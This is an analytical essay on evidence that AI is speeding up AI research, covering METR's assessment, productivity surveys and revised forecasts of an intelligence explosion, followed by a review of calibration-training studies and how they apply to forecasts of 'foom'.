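The scores on METR's graph may partly reflect a one-off jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph and found that the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by improvement at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had argued against a jump as the only explanation because the newer unreleased models stayed on the faster trend.

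The estimated speedup from AI depends heavily on how much of the increase is due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. If AI is responsible for half the increase, the figure is 1.45. If we instead use the all-developer estimate of 1.4 with the 80% share, the figure is about 1.3.

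More data should help separate these explanations. If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue at roughly the new pace or slow as its easy gains run out. If AI caused it, the pace should keep rising as the AI improves, unless something else slows the research.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

METR had already shown that people who use AI every day can be very wrong about how much it helps them. In its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

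A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the programmers thought it had taken about 80. They had just done the work and still misjudged the direction of the effect. The trial tested a small group using the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers today. It remains useful as evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their own speed.

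METR repeated the experiment in late 2025 and found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, figures it believes are too low. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a study in which they might have to work without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adds that METR suspected tasks were also less likely to be included if developers expected AI to help with them. Fair trials of this kind become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

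Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In an April 2026 survey, their average estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. In informal polls in October, where they voted by adding emoji to messages, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the October result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey for its sample size, wording and broad answer categories, and pointed out that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

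Counting code is a way to measure productivity without relying on people's impressions. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implied that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive.

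Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a twelvefold gain for each researcher can be consistent with a company's models improving only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the second. To double the overall pace, algorithms must therefore improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure is right if algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, and the higher one if they supplied half. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
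- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more help to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, the necessary gain might be about 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the calculation is too rough to confirm their answer. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt used a different conversion and estimated that making employees four times as fast at everything they do would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, a fourfold speedup would be enough to explain nearly all of METR's result.

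People also can't use the 2025 trial to correct later self-reports. The programmers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a later self-report of 12 by 1.5 gives 8, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same while the tools and the work have changed.

### A forecast that missed

Uncertainty about such reports contributed to a notable forecasting error that year. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's later trial as roughly a lower bound. He also considered the April survey's figure of 4, which he thought was probably too high, and Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. He settled on an estimate of 2 for the programmers.

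With inputs like this, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of at least 1.7. When METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.7.

Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was surprised by their surprise, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x alongside its Claude Opus 5.5 model.

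The forecasters were among the best-known believers in a fast takeoff, but they underestimated the acceleration. A critic who assumes that believers always overestimate speed would have corrected their forecast in the wrong direction. But a single miss, on an outcome they had given a 4% chance, does not establish that they were overconfident.

The forecast may not have missed, either, because 1.7 is an estimate and the true speed-up could be well below it. Suppose a true speed-up of at least 1.7 would make METR's findings ten times as likely as a lower one would. Someone who trusted the August model would then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only about 29%. To be nearly sure of it, they would need stronger evidence or an independent reason to think the model was wrong.

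Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong but could not establish why, even after trying changes to its parameters and structure. They called the analysis "highly preliminary", but inferred that each further point on the capabilities index must recently have sped up research more than earlier points had. Based on the August model, they had not expected so large an effect so soon.

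They then used several methods to predict when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
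| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The group now expects this AI in 2027, which is a large change. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

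The six dates in the table are close together but not independent, because several of the methods rely on the same company's records or on METR's estimate. One error could therefore move many of the dates at once. The last method is especially sensitive to which runs are selected. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, it gave a later date because growth in the selected runs was slower.

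Mowshowitz is somewhat less confident about 2027. He thinks the change is in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and he asked people who had changed their minds whether they were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on METR's graph. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates, and that any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is bad.

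The August forecasts of dates held up better than the forecast of the speed-up. Lifland's 80% range for AI that makes human programmers unnecessary ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range was wide enough to include the possibility he now considers likely, although he had put most of his probability on later years.

### AI doing research without people

METR measured how much faster people improve models when they work with AI. An intelligence explosion would also require AI to do the parts of this work that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

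For now, AI mainly helps people do their research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI writing the code, they tried far more ideas. This kind of help can speed up research a lot even if the AI contributes few good ideas.

Anthropic has also published figures on how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

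The share of tasks that AI has automated is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI instantly finished half the work in a project and people did the rest one step at a time at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast. If AI finished 90% of the work, the project would go ten times as fast, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. AI also helps people with tasks it cannot finish alone, which would make the gain larger at every stage. But if the last tasks include the most important parts of training a model, a steady rise in the number of automated tasks may not show when AI will be able to do those parts.

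### From twice as fast to an intelligence explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who had helped to estimate the returns parameter, separated two conclusions that people were drawing from the assessment. He strongly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, because AI was better at the work than he had realised and was improving faster. He only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. He explained the difference by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

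1. *Better AI provides more research labour.* A moderate rise in the capabilities index had recently brought a large rise in useful labour, so this link looked much stronger than he had thought.
2. *More labour produces more research overall.* If a shortage of experiments made extra labour almost worthless, AI could not have doubled the pace of progress. That counts against the strictest bottleneck theories. But experiments could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible.
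3. *More research produces better AI.* Some of the recent gains came from unusually productive methods, such as new ways of training models by trial and error. He considered this link slightly stronger than before.

Davidson concluded that the question "still could go either way". His second point, which counts against the bottleneck theories, assumes that METR is right to attribute most of the acceleration to AI. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right instead, the effect of extra labour has been tested much less, and the evidence against those theories is weaker.

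Naam's sceptical case, published in September, concerns the strength of this loop. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam as arguing that an explosion is not imminent, which is a more modest claim than that it is impossible. AI can make useful improvements to itself without causing an explosion if the loop is too weak to be self-sustaining. If the loop had a fifth of the strength required, for example, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, adding up to 12.5%.

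METR's assessment, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, does not rule this out, because a one-off doubling of the pace would look the same as the first stage of an explosion. The strength of the loop depends on how much each further improvement speeds up research, which a single estimate of the pace cannot show. Still, if Lifland and Davidson are right that AI's effect on research has been growing quickly, the loop has probably become stronger, and it could strengthen further as AI does more of the work.

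*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes continued acceleration more plausible, but Anthropic's redactions include the evidence about bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR could rule them out.

At a steady 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress would take more than five years. Fitting ten years of progress into two weeks, which is closer to what "foom" meant in 2008, would require the present speed-up to double about seven more times.

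Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations depend heavily on small differences in the data. Suppose AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times the old pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The increase over the old pace then grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be almost ten times as fast as the old pace by November 2027. But if the May figure was really 1.5, the same calculation gives only about 2.4 times.

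Nobody has measured AI's contribution in May accurately enough to choose between these figures, and the estimate for November could be wrong by more than the difference between them. It is reasonable to expect AI research to go much faster in 2027. But being confident of a jump within weeks would require evidence that the pace can increase another hundredfold, and METR's data cover only the first doubling.

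## What calibration training changes

People who forecast the speed of a takeoff may wait years to learn whether their ranges were too narrow. Calibration training gives them faster feedback, on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. In most experiments, the training makes people less overconfident on questions like the ones they practised on, but it is less clear that they become better judges of what they know.

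### A typical session

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the basic exercise. The trainee assigns probabilities to factual statements, checks which are true and keeps a record. After a few hours and hundreds of statements, she may notice that she is right only 65% of the time when she says 80%. She then starts saying 65% when she feels that sure.

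Hubbard Decision Research sells a fuller version as a three-to-four-hour online course, which Kelly and Mandel describe in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Trainees take six tests with 200 questions in total. Half are true-or-false statements, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, and trainees rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The other half ask for a range that the trainee is 90% sure contains some number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test, trainees see the correct answers and compare their score with the score a calibrated person would expect.

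The course teaches a routine of four steps for each question:

1. Choose a first answer. For a range, start extremely wide and then narrow it.
2. Compare the answer with a bet. The trainee imagines winning $1,000 if she is right, or spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with the probability she stated. If she said 90% and would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should lower her figure or widen her range.
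3. Assume the answer is wrong and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem.
4. Make whatever adjustment the last test suggested.

A calibrated trainee who gives twenty 90% ranges should expect about 18 to contain the truth. According to the course, trainees who score below 14 are probably overconfident. That warning is sound, but a score of 14 or more is weak evidence of good calibration, because someone whose ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time would score that high on nearly four tests in five.

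### Fast learning and limited transfer

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments. In the first, participants answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they spent five to ten minutes discussing their calibration curve and other scores. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

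People who improve that quickly have probably learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 80% where they used to say 95%. That adjustment should work only on tasks where the original error was similar. Consistent with this, participants improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. The two experiments trained only 24 people and compared their scores before and after feedback.

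Feedback can also improve forecasts of real events. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal asked people to make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly because they became less overconfident. Others received feedback on their discrimination, which is how well their forecasts separated winners from losers, and did not improve on any measure.

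*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, a more recent study, suggests that general training can help with a specific subject. In a tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence, and improved the students' Brier scores. The study was exploratory, and its result depends on matching students with similar measured characteristics, so unmeasured differences, such as how seriously each student took the tournament, may have affected it.

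Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which feedback on performance improved calibration, and two, from 1988 and 2023, in which it did not. They also cite a 2022 study in which training people to reflect on their own thinking had little effect on calibration.

### Learning about the subject

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested whether teaching people more about a subject reduces their overconfidence, as it should if overconfidence comes simply from ignorance. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half hard and half easy, to 84 students who knew little about art history. The students gave the probability that each artwork came from the later of two periods. Stone and Opel then randomly assigned the students to three groups.

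Students in one group each received two to five minutes of individual feedback on their calibration, and many were advised to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the art of the four periods involved. The control group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

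| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides | Correct, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Correct, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 56% → 58% | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 73% → 75% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 57% → 71% | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 74% → 81% |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 58% → 60% | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 75% → 79% |

Students who received calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence on hard slides by about six points more than a control group that received none. They did this mostly by avoiding 0% and 100% and choosing figures between 30% and 70%. They became no better at telling the periods apart. On easy slides they ended up slightly underconfident, though their change was not clearly different from the control group's.

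The lecture had almost the opposite effect. The students' accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but only seven on the easy ones, while their confidence rose by about 15 points on both. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so the students reasonably but wrongly assumed that they had learned a great deal.

Because this comparison was randomised, it is better evidence of cause and effect than before-and-after scores. But the whole experiment took two hours, so it cannot show how long the gains lasted.

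### The Good Judgment Project

Much larger and longer trials took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as elections, wars and missile tests. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that training in probability, working in teams, and putting the best forecasters together each improved accuracy in the first two years.

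The training took at most an hour. It taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common biases. It warned against overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short test with feedback. The researchers randomly chose who received the training and who worked in online teams of about 15.

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly half a million forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. They compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes occurred.

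| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone. In 100 forecasts, they were right about two fewer times than they expected, instead of about four. Nearly two-thirds of the change came from lower confidence and the rest from being right slightly more often. The improvement among people working in teams was about as large but not statistically significant.

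The benefit of training lasted through each forecasting year of about nine months, which is unusually good evidence that it endures. But all the forecasters also received regular updates on their Brier scores, and Moore and colleagues think this feedback may have helped preserve the gains. Feedback and experience alone did not seem to improve calibration, since people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers.

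The most extreme forecasts remained a problem. Forecasters claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95%. Hit rates dipped for forecasts near 100% in all four groups, trained and untrained. IARPA had tried to exclude questions with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of a "yes", so the tournament gave people little practice with very unlikely events.

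*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports accuracy over all four years. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained forecasters in successive years. These figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so if training led some of the weaker forecasters to drop out, part of the difference would reflect who stayed.

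Returning forecasters kept their original assignment, so the four years are not four separate trials either. Among people who were new in the second, third and fourth years, training improved scores by 10%, 3% and 7%. None of those differences was statistically significant, though the groups were small. Because all three were in the same direction and the first-year result was clear, training probably has a real but modest benefit.

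Some of that benefit may have come from extra effort. Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often, and people who revised more often were more accurate. In the first and third years, Chang and colleagues found signs that revising more often explained part of training's effect.

In the first year, the team also tested a course that taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. It improved Brier scores by 11%, about as much as the probability training, but Moore and colleagues report that it had no effect on calibration or overconfidence. A course can therefore make forecasts more accurate without making people better at judging their own accuracy.

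### Bias, noise and information

Forecasts can improve because people make fewer systematic errors, make fewer random errors, or know more. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the Good Judgment Project's data to estimate how much each contributed.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance for each of many events. One forecaster always says 50%, which is bias. Another says 10% half the time and 50% the other half, for no good reason, which is noise. Both are always 20 points away from 30%, which adds 0.04 to each forecaster's average Brier score. A third forecaster has better information and can tell which events are more likely.

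Because random error can look like overconfidence, as described earlier, training that makes the second forecaster more consistent would also reduce her measured overconfidence.

Satopää and colleagues examined forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each kind of improvement removed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
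|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

For people working alone, almost nine-tenths of the gain from training came from less noise in their forecasts. Training hardly changed their bias, which in this analysis means a tendency to overrate or underrate the chance that things will change. Trained forecasters overrated that chance almost as much as untrained ones did. Only teamwork clearly reduced this bias, perhaps because the organisers told team members to challenge one another's reasoning.

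The researchers suspect that training helped people turn hunches into numbers more consistently. A trained forecaster may understand, for example, that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, whereas 90% means only 9 to 1. They add that people can reduce noise by being more cautious and avoiding extreme figures, which is how Stone and Opel's students reduced their overconfidence.

The split depends on a statistical model that counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, so errors the model does not describe could also be counted as noise. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known amounts of bias and noise, and it recovered those amounts well. The finding that noise matters most is probably sound, but the exact percentages are less certain.

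### The separate techniques

Good Judgment's training combined several techniques, and Moore and colleagues cannot say which reduced overconfidence. The evidence for each technique alone is uneven.

*Considering the opposite* means asking why one's first judgement might be wrong. *Overconfident Pessimism* calls it the most broadly useful technique and quotes the psychologist Richard Larrick, who thinks it works because people otherwise consider too narrow a sample of the evidence. But Kelly and Mandel say that similar questioning methods, which prompt people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have received little support.

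The premortem is a version of the same technique, and its effect on confidence depends on how people use it. Someone who expects a project to succeed imagines that it has failed and explains why. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that someone who thinks a technology won't be possible for 50 years should imagine that it exists in 20 years and explain how it came about. Another reader had tried premortems and found they never produced a new idea.

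*Estimating the low and high ends separately* has clearer support. In Soll and Klayman's experiment, described earlier, it raised the hit rate by making ranges wider and better centred on the truth, though they were still too narrow. The technique changes how the question is asked, so it can help someone who has had no training.

*Starting from base rates* means first asking how often similar events have happened, then considering what is special about this one. In the fourth year of the tournament, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes were the most accurate. But the forecasters chose when to use the method, and may have used it on questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

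The same data show how misleading such a correlation can be. Forecasts were least accurate when people ticked the box for post-mortem analysis, probably because people tend to write post-mortems after they have gone wrong. Satopää and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, because people working alone went on overestimating the chance of change even though the training told them to use base rates. Using a base rate properly requires choosing a set of similar cases and collecting the facts about them, which takes skill and effort.

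*Averaging several people's forecasts* reliably reduces noise. If two people independently make the second forecaster's random errors, saying 10% or 50% when the evidence supports 30%, averaging their forecasts halves the extra Brier score from 0.04 to 0.02. If both always say 50%, averaging changes nothing. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved forecasts from geopolitical tournaments almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew.

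Averaging can even produce underconfidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts should be about 93% sure. For this reason, the Good Judgment Project's statisticians often moved averaged forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. This adjustment would be a mistake if all three people had relied on the same fact.

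### Better judgement or just less confidence

Most trials test people who start out overconfident, so anything that lowers their confidence will improve their scores, whether or not they have learned to recognise what they know. Kelly and Mandel's 2024 study of the Hubbard course, partly by luck, separated lower confidence from better recognition of what one knows.

Researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before a calibration training course and again afterwards, usually within a few days. Each test was about the populations of large cities, and had 20 true-or-false statements and 20 questions that asked for a range the analyst was 90% sure contained the answer. The analysts were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about the true-or-false statements.

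After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but they became even more underconfident on the true-or-false statements. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to one, but the average is close to zero only because two opposite errors cancelled out. The published figures imply that the analysts were still more than ten points overconfident about ranges and more than ten points underconfident about the statements.

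Kelly and Mandel found that the analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other, as would be expected if they had become better at judging their own knowledge. They concluded that the course had mainly made people less confident. The study had no control group, so taking the test a second time could explain some of the change, but it would not easily explain why overconfidence shrank while underconfidence grew.

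The course materials may have encouraged this result. They cover overconfidence far more than underconfidence and include several warnings that trainees will probably be overconfident. In the premortem, trainees look only for reasons to doubt an answer. This could harm the analysts' real work, because an earlier study of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts found that the forecasts were underconfident.

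The company also shows trainees how much earlier customers improved, but it has a financial interest in those figures, and Kelly and Mandel note that independent researchers seldom test such courses rigorously. This course clearly improved trainees' results on 90% ranges but worsened them on true-or-false statements, so a company that measured only the ranges would have reported a clear success.

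Other experiments suggest that confidence depends on how well people think they have just done. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 study in which participants answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. In a 1997 study of vocabulary, people who saw the answers became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. A trainer can therefore raise or lower people's confidence through the choice of practice questions.

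The Good Judgment Project's results are more encouraging. Its training warned against both overconfidence and underconfidence, and trained forecasters ended up close to calibrated rather than underconfident. But as a group they would have been overconfident without the training, so the trial does not show how the same hour of training would affect people who start out underconfident.

### Long-range forecasts

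The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, while quiz questions take seconds. When a reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* asked whether practice on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts, its author, Luke Muehlhauser, knew of no study showing this. He still thought it likely, because most people are very overconfident and training lowers their confidence. This assumes that people are also overconfident about long-term questions. Kelly and Mandel's analysts show that a person can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, even when both concern the same subject.

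There is also a theoretical objection, which rests on the independence requirement described earlier. Kadane and Lichtenstein wrote in 1982 that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", although Lichtenstein had helped to run the classic training experiments.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of trick coin in equal numbers, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. A forecaster who cannot tell which kind she has gives a 50% chance of heads to each of the next 100 tosses. About 90 or about 10 of them will be heads, so her calibration will look very poor, even though nobody with the same information could have done better. If a trainer saw 90 heads and told her to say 90% in future, the advice would improve her forecasts for that coin but make her forecasts for new coins worse on average. Forecasts that all depend on how one technology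 develops have the same problem, which trivia questions on unrelated subjects largely avoid.

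## What calibration training can and cannot correct in beliefs about foom

Calibration training can correct several faults in how people think about foom, even though nobody can practise on foom itself. Suppose Leo says that foom is almost certain and Ruth says that it is practically impossible.

They should first replace these words with numbers and agree on what the numbers describe. Leo means that the whole AI industry will make ten years of progress in one. Ruth means that a single laboratory won't overtake the world within weeks, the scenario debated in 2008. Leo gives that scenario only a 10% chance, so much of their disagreement was over what a word meant. They settle on the slower version and write down that by the end of 2035, AI will make at least as much progress in twelve months as it would in ten years at the average pace of 2020 to 2025. Leo gives this a 90% chance and Ruth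 1%. Each exercise below starts again from those two figures.

### Narrow ranges and neglected arguments

Leo and Ruth both rely on estimates of r, the returns parameter. To keep the sums simple, suppose both think the jump will happen only if r is above 1, although the real connection is looser. Leo's best guess is 1.2, and he is 90% sure that r is between 0.95 and 1.52. Ruth prefers the estimate from computer chess, 0.83, and is 90% sure that r is between 0.73 and 0.95. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, these ranges imply their credences in the jump, which are 90% for Leo and 1% for Ruth.

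Both then take a calibration course and find that their 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. If they are just as overprecise about r, they need ranges about 2.4 times as wide on the log scale. Leo's range becomes 0.68 to 2.12, and his credence in the jump falls to 70%. Ruth's range becomes 0.60 to 1.14, and her credence rises to 17%. The gap between their credences shrinks from 89 points to 53, though neither has learned anything new about AI. How much they should widen their ranges is uncertain, as with any correction based on quiz answers.

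Real forecasters also give ranges that cannot all be right. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's figures for its model of AI progress with those of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Epoch's 80% range had algorithms improving by a factor of 1.62 to 4.47 a year, while the superforecasters' 90% range was 1.23 to 1.58. For yearly growth in spending, Epoch's range was 34% to 91% and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. The ranges do not overlap for either quantity, so at least one group had to be wrong about each.

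Practice can also bring out arguments that a person has never considered. Leo imagines that it is 2036 and the jump has not happened. His explanation is that automated researchers spent years waiting for scarce chips to run their experiments. He had ignored this possibility when he chose 90%. If he now thinks there is a 25% chance that a chip shortage rules out the jump, his credence falls to 0.75 × 90%, or about 68%. Ruth imagines that the jump has happened because AI became so good at choosing experiments that it needed few of them. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become this good, and a 30% chance of the jump if it does, which raises her credence to about 4%. If either of them had already allowed for these possibilities, they should not change their credence, because that would count the same argument twice.

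Studying the other side's case may do little to change people's forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

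The researchers thought that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament, after four months in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Imagining the opposite outcome will probably help Leo most with objections he has never considered, and may do little about those he has already rejected.

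### The expected-update test

A person's credence today should also equal the average of the credences they might hold after some future evidence, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains this test of consistency.

Suppose someone gives foom 30%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's evidence will move her to 80%, and a 40% chance that it will move her to 5%. Her expected future credence is

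0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%

Her 30% is therefore inconsistent with her own expectations, but the test doesn't show which figure to change. She could raise the 30% to 50%, or she could keep it and decide that the alarming evidence has only a one-in-three chance of appearing, or that it would move her to about 47% instead of 80%.

This rule allows predictable changes of mind, though people often think it forbids them. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She is 99% sure that her credence will rise, but only by one point, and the 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

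Carlsmith failed the test himself. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these figures imply a risk of only about 8% once such AI exists. He expected to be much more worried than that when he imagined facing machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

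Under this rule, you can give at most a 50% chance to your credence ever doubling and at most a 10% chance to its ever rising tenfold. Ruth, at 1%, must therefore be at least 90% sure that she will never reach 10%. But she also says there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by 2030, and that if it could, she would give the jump a 20% chance. Together, those answers imply a credence of at least 6%, though she puts it at 1%.

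Leo's problem is the same in reverse. He gives a 30% chance that AI research will be going no faster at the end of 2028 than it is now, and says his credence would then fall to 40%. Even if he became certain of the jump in every other case, his average credence would be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 40%, or 82%, so he can't consistently be at 90% now.

Ruth may still expect to grow somewhat more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace of a boat heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If a sign would always be posted when there is no waterfall, the passengers have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks automated research is likely, but an explosion afterwards unlikely, is in a similar position. Her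 credence should rise slightly as automation approaches. A jump to 50% would mean that she had learned something surprising or had been wrong before.

Repeated swings in a person's credence can also be a warning sign. One reader of the essay calculated that someone with consistent credences should give at most a 0.5% chance to her credence moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Someone who expects to change her mind about foom with every week's news should probably average what she has read over a longer period.

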